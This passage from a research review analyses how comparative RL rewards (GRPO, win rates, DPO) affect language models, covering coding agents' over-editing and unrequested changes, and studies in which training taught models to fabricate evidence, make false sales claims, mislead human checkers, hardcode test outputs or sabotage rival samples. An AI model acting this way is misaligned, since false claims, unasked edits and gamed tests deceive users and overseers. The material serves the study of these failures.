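Plain GRPO at least doubled the length of chat answers, which Li and colleagues attribute to the reward model scoring long ones higher. The 4-billion-parameter model got worse on AlpacaEval, whose score adjusts for length. On math, answers became shorter on hard problems and longer on easier ones, where the additional 1,000 tokens did not improve accuracy. Both GRPO and GR³ compare outputs within a group, so the comparison alone cannot determine whether answers get longer or shorter.

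### Effort after passing

Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, measured how long coding agents keep working after solving a task. They saved the agent's patch (its code changes) after every step. Later they ran each distinct patch against the official tests of SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real software problems. The agents never saw those tests.

| Model and benchmark | Steps after first correct patch (median) | Share of those steps spent verifying | Runs that broke the patch and repaired it | Runs that ended with it broken |
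|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, Python tasks | 35% | 63% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Coder, nine languages | 37% | 62% | 10% | 8% |
| Laguna-XS.2, Python tasks | 60% | 59% | 11% | 5% |
| Laguna-XS.2, nine languages | 54% | 48% | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna, Python tasks | 36% | 55% | 8% | 4% |

The first two columns cover successful runs, and the last two cover every run that reached a correct patch. Stopping at the first correct patch would have saved much of the work and prevented the final failures. But the agent has no access to the hidden test results, and Cim and colleagues accept that some verification is necessary. The delay is therefore an upper limit on wasted effort. It would be fairer to measure perfectionism from the point when the agent has good evidence of success.

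Reasoning models show a similar pattern before they reply. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that 41% to 52% of reasoning tokens in five models came after the model first reached its final answer. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) sampled answers at intervals during the reasoning of six models and found that, on average, 64.3% of thinking tokens came after the point of highest measured accuracy. Some of this later reasoning may still have been useful checking.

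### Unrequested changes

Counting changed lines can make useful work look like perfectionism. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful patches from 18 models. They removed each block of changed code in turn, reran the task's tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

On SWE-bench Verified, the typical agent patch changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer's, but most of the extra edits added tests or documentation. About 11% of the agents' code blocks were unneeded, compared with 14% of the developers'. On a stricter check that also compared the program's behavior with the developer's version, the agents did slightly worse than the developers. Of the unneeded blocks tested, 89% changed what the program did.

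Most of the unneeded code was already in the patch when the agent's own tests first passed. When Goel and colleagues cut runs off at that point, 97.3% of the patches still solved the task, but the share of needed code rose only from 70% to 71%. A developer therefore has to measure unrequested changes separately from the work an agent does after its tests pass.

*When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) categorized the unnecessary changes in 530 successful but heavily overedited repairs by five frontier models. The models had added broad checks or fallbacks in 64% of the repairs, solved the task again instead of patching the code in 63%, and added features in 24%. Telling models to preserve the existing code consistently reduced overediting. Extra caution can also break a working solution. In one case from *Adversarial Review* (2026), an agent working alone passed the tests with a 24-line patch.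 When a reviewing agent asked what would happen if a user called a certain function separately, the main agent added code for that case, and the resulting 32-line patch failed.

Some agents make changes when the user has requested none. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) continued 100 real coding sessions with a simulated user who only asked questions. Kimi K3 edited files in 31 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When the simulated user asked how feasible an idea was, DeepSeek replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally." These counts include edits to comments and documentation, which a human checker had not considered violations.

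The wording of the task can also change the result. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which removing an explicit statement of what the agent was allowed to do raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0% to 17.1%.

### Failure to stop

In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user ask five models to improve 60 small, clean programs ten times in a row, without ever naming a problem to fix. Most of the measurable improvement came in the first turn, yet the models left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns. On the shorter programs, Claude Opus 4.8 first stopped editing after about three turns on average. It then resumed, and its later changes added up to 6.7 times the length of the original code. Models also edited code in turns where they said no change was needed, although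 these statements were identified by a keyword search that may have misclassified some.

Jiang and colleagues blame sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user. Their simulated user kept asking for more, so a model could fail their test just by obeying. A test of perfectionism should have the user say that the work is good enough. The closest evidence is in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), which surveys studies where models kept reasoning after being told to answer directly or being given the correct answer.

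More reasoning does not reliably help an agent recognize when no change is needed. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) asked agents to fix bugs that did not exist. GPT-5.4 mini correctly made no change 61.5% of the time at low reasoning effort and 65.8% at the highest setting, a difference within the margin of error. Changing the prompt helped more. Recognizing that further work is pointless may not be enough to make an agent stop. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents rarely stopped querying and answered, even after judging a source's results useless five times.

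To test whether a policy keeps revising work that is already acceptable, a developer can give it finished outputs with their test results and vary the user's response. The user might say nothing, say "this is good enough", or ask for improvements. Some of the outputs should contain a serious flaw, because otherwise a policy that never checks anything would get a perfect score. The developer can then count how often the policy leaves sound work alone and how often it reports or fixes the flaws.

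### Competing explanations

None of these measurements isolates comparison as the cause. Most come from finished models whose training differed in many ways. Even where researchers controlled the training, the results could also have other explanations.

In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and rewarded only correctness and format. Words associated with checking became more frequent, even in the text after the correct answer, although nothing rewarded thoroughness separately. They argue that GRPO gives every token in a successful output the same credit, including needless text after the answer. Early in training, successful outputs repeated their answers slightly more often than failed ones on the same prompts, so training could reinforce the repetition along with the reasoning that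 worked. A method without a group comparison could also reinforce needless text if it credited whole outputs.

To fix this, they cut a successful output short after its answer, check that it is still correct, and rank the shortened version above the original. The original can then get a negative advantage despite being correct, but this time the penalty discourages needless checking. When they update on the original, they leave out the part both versions share so that the useful reasoning isn't penalized.

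A broader argument is that strong optimization in general causes the problem. On this view, developers train models on tasks at the edge of their ability, which leaves no room for anything that doesn't raise the score. The models then learn to put completing the task ahead of restraint, helpfulness and respect for the user's intent. Similarly, a student who barely passes must concentrate on grades and has less room to develop other interests than one who finds school easy. The proposed remedy is to train less intensively, on easier tasks, and accept slightly lower performance.

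This is an argument by analogy, supported by incidents in which models broke rules to finish tasks. Those incidents don't show whether the cause was the amount of training or flaws in the reward. If lack of slack causes perfectionism, hard tasks should produce the most. If small secondary rewards cause it, the pressure should be greatest on easy tasks, where all the outputs in a group often pass.

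A developer could separate these explanations by training copies of one model and changing one thing at a time. To test the content of the reward, they could replace a small bonus for extra checks with an equal bonus for brevity. To test the comparison, they could replace the group mean with a critic's prediction and, separately, add division by the standard deviation. The earlier proof implies that the group mean should make little difference by itself, while the division should strengthen whichever habit the bonus rewards. Training another copy only on pass/fail rewards, and measuring it throughout the run on tasks of different difficulty, would show how much perfectionism develops without any bonus. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved both quality and diversity when rewards were noisy, but it did not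 measure effort after passing.

### When more effort is worthwhile

Developers often want the pressure to continue. A standard that was demanding for last year's model may be trivial for this year's, and users benefit when a correct explanation also becomes clear. Persistence can also find answers that a reasonable search misses. For example, if a user asks how an obscure video game rule works and no website explains it, an agent may find the answer by reading the game's source code.

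The benchmark's standard may also be too low. Goel and colleagues cite a study in which software maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench. They also planted small bugs in the agents' finished code. For 5% of these bugs, the official tests missed the bug but tests that the agents had added or strengthened caught it. Some work that looks unnecessary by the benchmark's standard therefore protects the user.

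Whether to continue depends on the likely benefit of the next step and the effort and risk it involves. Checking a medical dose a second time may be worthwhile even if it finds an error only once in a thousand cases, but checking a birthday message a tenth time is not. Rewriting the message after the user has approved it could also make it worse.

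## Testing for deception as a way of winning

A policy can also beat its rivals with a false claim that the judge accepts. Suppose an online shop uses a policy to write descriptions of a phone case. Seven of eight samples describe the case accurately, and the judge gives each 8 out of 10. The eighth falsely says that the case is waterproof. It gets 8.5 if the judge misses the falsehood and 2 if the judge catches it. Deception here means a false or misleading claim that earns reward because a judge accepts it, whether or not the policy recognizes the claim as false.

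### When an accurate output loses

The threshold formula for abstentions and refusals also gives the rate at which the grader has to miss the false claim before that claim earns more, on average, than an accurate description.

| Training signal | Miss rate above which the false claim earns more |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail at 5 | never |
| Grader's mark | 92% |
| Win rate | 50% |
| Grader's mark, full GRPO | 50% |
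| Best of eight gets 1, others 0 | 12.5% |
| Pass/fail at 8.2 | 0% |

When the reward is the grader's mark, the false claim gains half a point if it succeeds and loses six if it fails. Win rates and full GRPO don't reflect the size of these gains and losses, so the claim only has to succeed more than half the time. As with risk-taking, a pass mark of 5 removes the incentive to lie, but with a pass mark of 8.2, accurate work always fails, so lying can't lower the reward. Absolute rewards can therefore also encourage deception if honest outputs can't reach the standard.

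When the false claim ranks above the accurate descriptions, some methods discard the accurate ones, while DPO and GRPO make them less likely. GRPO did the same to the refusals that ranked below a misjudged harmful reply.

### How judges create honest losers

Judges make this kind of mistake more often when they compare outputs than when they score them one at a time. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had four open language models judge pairs of chatbot answers. They then rewrote each losing answer in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style, without changing its facts or correcting its errors. These rewrites reversed about 35% of the pairwise verdicts but only 9% of the verdicts based on separate scores.

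Tripathi and colleagues also gave the judges pairs in which both answers followed every formatting instruction, which was the only thing the judges were supposed to assess. The judges gave the two answers identical scores 85% to 93% of the time, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, so one of two faultless answers almost always lost. The results show that a direct comparison gives confident wording more influence than scoring does, and invented details often come with confident wording. They don't show how often a false claim would win, because the experiment varied the answers' style but not their truth.

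Some wrong verdicts are noise. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority. These random errors hurt accurate and deceptive outputs equally, so they mostly cancel over many comparisons, unlike a consistent preference for confident falsehoods.

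### Moloch's Bargain

The best-known experiment on competition and deception in language models comes from El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on three tasks: writing sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task used 1,024 real product descriptions, biographies or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

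For each source, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated audience members read both, wrote their thoughts and chose one. GPT-4o-mini played all twenty, using short biographies of characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou trained the model in one of two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trained it to reproduce the message that the majority preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it, and discarded the other message. Text feedback did the same but also trained the model to predict the audience's thoughts about both messages.

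The trained models beat the originals in every task, with win rates 0.1 to 7.5 percentage points above an even split. GPT-4o then checked the test messages for several kinds of harmful content. The table gives the percentage of messages it flagged, with the relative change in brackets.

| Check | Model | Before | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 (+57%) | 1.27 (+40%) |
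| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 (+6%) | 2.60 (+14%) |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 (+22%) | 7.23 (+27%) |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 (+26%) | 6.41 (+26%) |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 (+12%) | 29.87 (+12%) |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 (+6%) | 24.97 (+8%) |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 (+139%) | 4.79 (+189%) |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 (−15%) | 5.53 (−29%) |
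| Social media: harmful encouragement | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 (+6%) | 1.86 (+16%) |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 (+27%) | 1.37 (+40%) |

In one sales example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. A post about a bombing changed "at least 78" deaths to 80.

El and Zou also tested the Llama sales model on people. Thirty-eight participants compared its pitches for 49 products with those of the original model and chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). The simulated audience had favored the trained model by almost the same margin.

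### How far the results go

El and Zou say that misalignment rose in nine out of ten cases, which is right if each combination of model and check counts as one case. If the two training methods are counted separately, misalignment rose in 18 of 20 cases, and both exceptions are Llama's results for disinformation on social media.

Many of the increases are small in absolute terms. Qwen's 57% rise in sales misrepresentation is an increase from 9 to about 15 flagged pitches in 1,024, which could easily be chance. Only Qwen's increase in disinformation on social media is clearly too large to be chance, if each message counts as an independent sample. El and Zou ran each check three times, but this measures how consistent the checker is, not how much the results would vary if they trained the models again.

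The pattern also weakened when they replaced the biographies with demographic profiles that listed age, sex, education, income and whether the person lived in a city. With this audience, 13 of the 20 results rose. Populism and sales misrepresentation still increased for both models, but election disinformation was unchanged on average and harmful encouragement fell slightly. The trained models nevertheless won by larger average margins than before, so they can't have depended much on the behaviors that didn't increase.

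The checks are rough. The disinformation check flags any message that adds a number missing from the source, even if the number is true, and it misses false claims without numbers. The populism check flags charged phrases, which can be sincere. Four of the checks agreed well with human labels on 20 examples each, but the check for harmful encouragement missed four of ten harmful messages.

Deception also explains little of the trained models' success. Text feedback raised the share of Llama's sales pitches flagged for false claims by 0.32 percentage points. Even if every additional flagged pitch had gone from winning half its contests to winning all of them, the win rate would have risen by 0.16 points, compared with the 6.2-point gain when people judged the pitches. Unless the check missed nearly all the false claims, most of the improvement came from something else, such as livelier writing.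 The false claims look more like a by-product of training for appeal than the main reason the models won.

Neither training method directly makes losing messages less likely. Accurate messages can still become less likely, because keeping only the winner of two samples multiplies each message's share of the training data by twice its chance of winning. An accurate pitch that wins 40% of its contests therefore falls to 80% of its former share. The majority vote can also magnify a slight preference. If each of the 20 audience members independently has a 60% chance of preferring the false pitch, the majority will choose it about 81% of the time, with ties split evenly.

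This mechanism is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because it didn't train any models on an absolute measure of success, such as each audience member's separate rating of a single pitch. The increases might have come from training on the opinions of an audience that couldn't check the facts, whether or not the models had a rival. El and Zou leave tests of DPO and GRPO to future work.

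### Deception without a rival

Later evidence shows that a reward can increase deception even when the policy has no rival. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models to play the prosecutor in historical criminal trials from London's Old Bailey, with nobody arguing for the defense. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger Qwen model. The reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of guilt, plus a small bonus for correct format.

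Against a skeptical juror, whose belief began at 10%, the prosecutors invented about one piece of evidence per trial before training and more than six after 100 steps. The 4-billion-parameter model raised the juror's belief by 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. The trained model invented evidence in nearly all trials with the skeptical juror and in 73% of trials with a neutral juror, who began at 50%. It fabricated more when the juror was harder to persuade honestly, as the high pass mark in the phone-case example would predict. Fabrication also increased in house selling and nutrition advice, two settings that were not part of training.

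Wei and colleagues used GRPO, though, and its division by the standard deviation could have magnified small differences in persuasion.

An older experiment avoids that complication. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a programming model with a critic instead of a group mean. The model received an absolute reward of 1 if its program passed the problem's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. People given ten minutes to check each program approved the trained model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often than the original model's, although the programs were barely more likely to be correct. When both models' programs were wrong, people approved the trained model's 18.3 points more often. Wen and colleagues found a similar effect on reading questions, where they used a reward model fitted to people's choices between chatbot answers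 and approval of wrong answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. Deception thus grew under both absolute and comparative rewards, and the common factor was a judge that missed errors.

Rivalry might still add to the problem. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six models bid for contracts against a competitor, and what each bidder could actually deliver was private information. After a session, each model revised its written strategy, with no change to its parameters. When the instructions didn't mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% after the revision, and the share of its turns containing deception rose from 64% to 78%. Both figures rose for all six models. But the study had no version in which a bidder only had to meet a fixed standard, so it can't separate the effect of having a rival from the effect of trying to get the contract.

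Models can also deceive in competitive settings without further training. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) studied AI agents in a simulated market and classified 12.6% of their 2,583 emails to each other as misaligned, mostly because they made false factual claims. Agents were more likely to send such emails when their stock was low or after they had received one. Developers therefore need to measure deception before and after training.

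### Cheating and sabotage among people

People can win a tournament by making their rivals do worse as well as by doing better themselves. Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, argues that when pay depends on comparisons between workers, a firm can benefit from smaller pay differences because they reduce uncooperative behavior.

The tournament model from Lazear and Rosen, in which the marginal cost of effort equals (W₁ − W₂) · g(0), shows why. Lowering a rival's output by one unit helps as much as raising one's own, so workers also increase sabotage until its marginal cost reaches the same figure. Suppose the marginal cost is c times the amount of effort and k times the amount of sabotage. Each worker's average output, after the rival's sabotage, is then

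(W₁ − W₂) · g(0) · (1/c − 1/k)

If sabotage is twice as hard as effort, it cancels half the output that effort produces. If sabotage is easier than effort, a larger prize gap lowers everyone's output. Pay that depends only on a worker's own output removes the prize gap as a reason for sabotage.

Research on people supports both parts of the argument. According to *Discovery of Bias and Strategic Behavior in Crowdsourced Performance Assessment* (2019), earlier studies found that tournaments can make people work harder but can also lead them to sabotage each other, which can reverse the gain. When peer ratings decide who wins the prize, people also work less if they expect sabotage, since good work may not get a fair rating.

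*Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (2024) found this kind of sabotage in an online community whose members entered design contests and rated each other's entries. Skilled members gave zero stars mainly to other skilled members in the same contest. Past winners were more likely to sabotage others and to be sabotaged.

*Does joint liability reduce cheating in contests with agency problems?* (2025) studied contests in which a manager, like an athlete's coach, can influence whether the contestant cheats. Holding both liable significantly reduced cheating when fines were high. The theory predicted that joint liability would increase cheating when fines were low, but cheating did not increase in the experiment.

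When a policy is trained on win rates, a penalty for lying works only if the trainer applies it after the comparison. Suppose the grader gives a false waterproof claim −20 instead of 2 when it catches one. If the reward is the mark itself, the miss rate above which lying gets a higher average reward than accuracy rises from 92% to 98%. If the reward is the win rate, that threshold stays at 50%, because the caught description was already losing to the accurate ones. Subtracting 1 from the win rate of any caught description would raise the threshold to 75%.

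### Tactics a policy could learn from its own samples

A policy that competes with its own samples could learn to make false claims about its work or to break rules undetected, such as by writing a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected results. Each tactic raises the sample's own reward, so the policy can use it without knowing anything about the other samples.

Sabotage usually requires some contact with a rival. Samples for the same prompt normally can't see or change each other, so one can't damage another's work. It could if several agents trained in a shared workspace, where one could delete another's files. A reward that depends on the whole group makes a subtler form of sabotage possible, because GRPO then favors outputs that lower the scores of other outputs in the group.

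A policy has another way to win when a judge reads two outputs side by side. An output could warn that other answers to the question are unreliable, and training would reinforce the warning if it made the judge more suspicious of the rival output. Once every sample included the warning, none would gain an advantage from it, as with the forecasters who all exaggerated. A judge that reads one output at a time has no rival output to mark down.

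A policy could learn to rate its rivals unfairly if it also judged them and earned more when they lost. Training would have to reward the ratings themselves, so using the same model as a judge isn't enough. The policy could target past winners only if it could identify them, and anonymous samples from a single model have no record of past wins.

### An experiment that isolates the comparison

A developer could test whether comparison adds to deception by training copies of one model on the same source documents with the same judge, changing only how the judge's marks become rewards. The first copy would receive the mark minus the group mean, without dividing by the standard deviation. The second would receive its win rate, calculated from the same marks, and the third would receive a pass/fail reward that accurate work can earn.

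In the phone-case example, the mark and the win rate give opposite incentives only when the judge misses between 50% and 92% of false claims. The developer can set this miss rate by giving the judge the source document for a random share of the messages. If comparison encourages false claims, the copy trained on win rates should learn to make more of them than the other two copies. If all three learn to make them equally often, the judge's errors are the more likely cause.

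A separate checker with access to every source document should count the false claims. Wei and colleagues used the same model to act as the juror, to detect misaligned tactics and, in some runs, to penalize them. The penalty reduced detected tactics by more than half, but some of that reduction could reflect tactics that the detector no longer flagged.

Asking the trained model whether its claims are true is a useful addition to other tests for deception but a poor substitute for them. Wei and colleagues found that training made their prosecutors worse at recognizing invented evidence, so some fabrications were probably mistakes rather than lies. When they trained a model to recognize fabrications almost perfectly, it used misaligned tactics about as often as before.

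The test also needs many messages, because false claims can be rare. Detecting a rise in their rate from 0.91% to 1.43% with 80% power takes about 6,700 messages from each model, more than six times as many as El and Zou used. The developer should also train each copy several times, since a single run could end up making more false claims by chance.

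## Building a standard of acceptability into training

A developer who has written down what counts as good enough can build that standard into the reward, the baseline, the labels or the rule for awarding prizes. Changing the reward takes the least work and addresses the problem most directly.

### Capping the reward

In the three-answer rice question, the plain answer met the standard but earned 0.8, while the full answer earned 1. Suppose the developer gives both answers 1 and leaves the wrong answer at 0. The probabilities are still 0.5 for the full answer, 0.4 for the plain answer and 0.1 for the wrong answer, so the average reward is 0.9 and the pushes become +0.05, +0.04 and −0.09, respectively. The plain answer's logit now rises by 0.04 instead of falling by 0.008.

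If every acceptable output earns the maximum reward, the average reward can't exceed what an acceptable output earns, so the push on an acceptable output can't be negative. An acceptable answer can still lose probability, though, because the most common one gets the largest push. If the full answer had a probability of 0.85 and the plain one 0.05, their logits would rise by 0.085 and 0.005, and the plain answer would lose probability to the full one. A drift penalty counteracts this. With β = 0.2 and the original probabilities, the best policy gives the full answer about 56% and the plain one 44%, the same ratio as at the start. Under the uncapped reward, the plain answer was left with 23%.

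A capped reward can still give failing answers partial credit. With marks out of ten and a standard of 5, the reward can be the mark or 5, whichever is lower. Such a cap also discourages gambling. The gamble with even odds of scoring 2 or 10 tied with a steady 6 when the reward was the mark itself, but under the cap the gamble averages 3.5 and the steady 6 earns 5. Any bonus for style or format should be added before the cap, since adding it afterward would break the ties between acceptable answers again.

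Abstentions, refusals and probability forecasts need separate treatment. If "I don't know" earned as much as a right answer on every question, the policy would do best to answer only when it was certain, so abstention still needs its own reward. A refusal meets the standard on a harmful request but not on a harmless one. A proper scoring rule is no longer proper once its reward is capped, because some forecasters then do better by misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster earns 1 minus the Brier penalty, capped at 0.84. A report of 0.6 reaches the cap if the event happens, so a higher report earns no more in that case and earns less if the event doesn't happen. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 should therefore report 0.6, and so should one who believes it is 0.95.

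Capping has some experimental support, although the evidence concerns exploitation of the reward model more than acceptable outputs. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma2-2B with PPO, a policy-gradient method that uses a critic. With the raw reward, the model's scores kept rising while its ratings from a separate judge fell. After one pass through the data, its answers won 0.1% of length-adjusted comparisons with those of the model it started from. Capping the reward at 5.0 substantially reduced this problem.

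The 5.0 limit was a raw reward-model score, and the same score can mean different quality on different prompts, so the experiment didn't cap the reward at a consistent standard. It did show that more reward isn't always better. Where the limit is set also matters. When Fu and colleagues kept rewards within one standard deviation of their running average, the model won none of its comparisons, which may be because that limit rises with the scores.

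### Changing the baseline

A developer might instead keep the graded reward and subtract the standard from it. For the groups of marks that opened the first section, three baselines give these advantages:

| Marks | Group mean | Fixed at 5 | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 8, 7, 6 | +1.5, +0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | +4, +3, +2, +1 | +1.5, +0.5, −0.5, −1.5 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | +1.5, +0.5, −0.5, −1.5 | −1, −2, −3, −4 | −1, −2, −3, −4 |

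*CoRPO* uses the group mean or the minimum acceptable score, whichever is higher, as its baseline. A failed output therefore can't get a positive advantage. But once the group mean exceeds the minimum acceptable score, the method is the same as GRPO, and acceptable outputs below the mean get negative advantages. This is meant to keep training the policy to prefer better correct answers over worse ones. In the paper's experiments, the share of samples scored against the group mean rose from 30% to 80% during training.

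In the experiments, Qwen3-8B was trained to judge pairs of answers to coding or math problems. The model rated each answer from −2 to 2, and its reward depended on how far it rated the right answer above the wrong one. In one case it rated the wrong answer higher and earned −1. The group's average reward was −1.125, so GRPO gave this failure an advantage of +0.125, while CoRPO, whose baseline can't fall below 0, gave it −1. In a representative GRPO batch, 18% of the samples were failures with positive advantages.

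The next table gives results for the models trained on coding. A question counts as solved if any of 16 samples solves it, so both variety and accuracy can raise the figures.

| Questions | GRPO, halfway | CoRPO, halfway | GRPO, end | CoRPO, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard coding | 87.0% | 75.6% | 81.7% | 80.9% |
| Hard math | 66.2% | 66.2% | 78.8% | 81.2% |

Both methods solved all the easy and medium questions by the end. CoRPO learned hard coding problems more slowly and finished slightly ahead on math, which it hadn't trained on. The full math test had 157 questions, so a lead of 2.4 points on the hard ones amounts to fewer than four questions. An earlier version of the paper also tested a baseline fixed at the standard. That baseline beat GRPO by 1 to 14 points on all four tests outside the training task, but lost by 7 points on one of the two tests within the training task.

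These gains are puzzling, because a constant baseline shouldn't change what the policy learns on average. If the rice answers keep their original rewards and the baseline is fixed at 0.8, draws of the plain answer now have an advantage of zero. Draws of the full answer lower the plain answer's logit by 0.04 on average, and draws of the wrong answer raise it by 0.032. The expected change in the plain answer's logit is therefore −0.008, the same as before, even though the advantages look much more favorable to acceptable outputs.

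CoRPO's baseline isn't constant, because an output's own reward can raise the group mean, but the effect is small. In groups of K, the difference between two rewards is scaled by a factor between 1 − 1/K and 1, depending on how often the group mean exceeds the minimum. With groups of eight, the plain rice answer's average push stays between −0.003 and −0.008 whatever minimum the developer picks.

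So the measured effects need another explanation. One possibility is that the CoRPO experiments discarded groups in which every reward tied. Those groups contribute nothing under GRPO, but with a fixed minimum, a group of equal failures would have made all its outputs less likely, so discarding it changes the average update. Stale samples can't be the reason, because the experiments made only one update per batch.

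The order of events could matter too, because a positive advantage makes a lucky sample more likely to come up again, and the policy can settle on it early. *CoRPO* cites theoretical work in which baselines mainly control how aggressively a policy updates. Early in CoRPO's training, positive advantages contributed only about 0.3 times as much to the loss as negative ones, while in GRPO the two contributed about equally. The optimizer may also matter. Turning off weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks the model's parameters slightly at each step, raised CoRPO's score on the training task from 83% to 89%, a bigger change than most of the differences between the methods.

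*From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) got the opposite result when it replaced the group mean with a fixed baseline of 0.5 for right-or-wrong rewards. Training became unstable, and accuracy fell in the later stages. When all eight answers are right, this baseline gives each of them +0.5. The resulting updates cancel over many groups, but in any one batch they favor whichever answers happened to be sampled. A fixed baseline helped in one experiment and hurt in another, so it probably changes the noise and the path of training, not the goal.

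Niu and colleagues also tried a more direct protection, which limits the negative advantage of any correct output to −0.001. This helps less than it seems to, because draws of the full answer still take probability from the plain rice answer. In large groups, the push on the plain rice answer would change from −0.008 to about −0.003, and only the cap makes it positive.

### Letting raters declare a tie

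When the reward comes from comparisons, the standard of acceptability has to be built into the labels. Suppose a judge declares a tie whenever both rice answers are acceptable, and each tie counts as half a win. The full and plain answers then both have a win rate of 0.55, and the wrong answer has 0.05. The plain answer's push is +0.02, compared with −0.08 under an ordinary win rate. Relative rewards can therefore avoid punishing acceptable answers that aren't the best, provided that the judge doesn't rank acceptable answers against each other.

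People often choose "tie" or "both are bad" when they have those options. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studied votes between pairs of chatbot answers and found that 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", so more than a third had no winner. The study attributes part of a rise in "both are bad" votes to voters becoming more demanding. A standard based on raters' own sense of what is acceptable will therefore drift, so developers should write down the standard they want raters to use and date it.

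A plain tie doesn't record whether the two answers were good. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) gave its annotators four choices: A, B, a tie between equally good responses, or "both bad / cannot judge". This is better, but the last option groups two failures with pairs that nobody could assess. The choices also don't record whether the loser of a clear comparison was acceptable. Asking first whether each answer meets the standard, and then which is better, would capture all of this.

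"Both bad" votes can also supply the zero point that the Bradley-Terry model lacks. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025), which estimates how well different models do on a given prompt, adds an imaginary bad model with a score of zero. Two models with low scores are then more likely to get a "both bad" vote, so a score also indicates something about absolute quality. The method ranks models, but a reward model could use the same zero point.

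For DPO, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, replace the Bradley-Terry model with one that gives ties a probability. In one version, if d is the gap that DPO tries to widen, the first output wins with probability

σ(d − α)

the second wins with probability σ(−d − α), and the rest is the probability of a tie. They set α to about 1.1, which makes evenly matched outputs tie half the time. Training on a tied pair pulls d toward zero. At the start of training d is already zero, so the pair has no effect, whereas plain DPO would give it a weight of one half (times β). If other updates later widen the gap to 1, the tied pair pulls it back with a weight of about 0.37.

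A developer could label two sound refusals as a tie instead of picking a loser. The policy would then tend to keep them in the same proportion as the reference model does, much as the capped reward with a drift penalty did for the two rice answers. However, the tie controls only their relative likelihood, so both refusals could still become less likely together. The experiments also didn't cover refusals.

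Chen and colleagues tested the method on translation and summarization. For translation, a model wrote 32 translations of each sentence. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two closest in quality formed a tied pair. Plain DPO did worse when trained on both kinds of pair, with the slightly better output of each tied pair as the winner, than when trained on clear pairs alone. The variants that account for ties avoided this drop in performance and stayed closer to the reference model. Discarding tied pairs, as the developers of Llama 3 did, also avoids the drop, but it removes evidence that two outputs are equally good.

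*TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025) also trains on a third label for ties. *PLC-DPO* (2026) doesn't need the label, because it estimates how likely each pair is to be a tie and weakens the update accordingly. Its tests included replacing up to 30% of the training pairs with pairs of equal score. In video generation, *Reward Lightning* (2026) found that ordinary reward models often give the two members of a tied pair quite different scores, while a model trained with ties gives them nearly equal scores.

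Choosing better pairs doesn't give DPO a standard of acceptability. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) trained two models on 2,000 pairs of answers with equal scores, either both good or both bad. On a chat benchmark, the models' length-adjusted win rates were 2.7% and 4.2% after training on good pairs, and 2.9% and 3.3% after training on bad pairs. One would expect such small, inconsistent differences from a loss that depends only on the gap between two outputs.

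DPO-Positive adds a penalty whenever the preferred output becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025) describes using this method to train a Polish language model. The penalty addresses likelihood displacement, but it doesn't protect an acceptable output that lost its comparison.

### Labeling each output as good or bad

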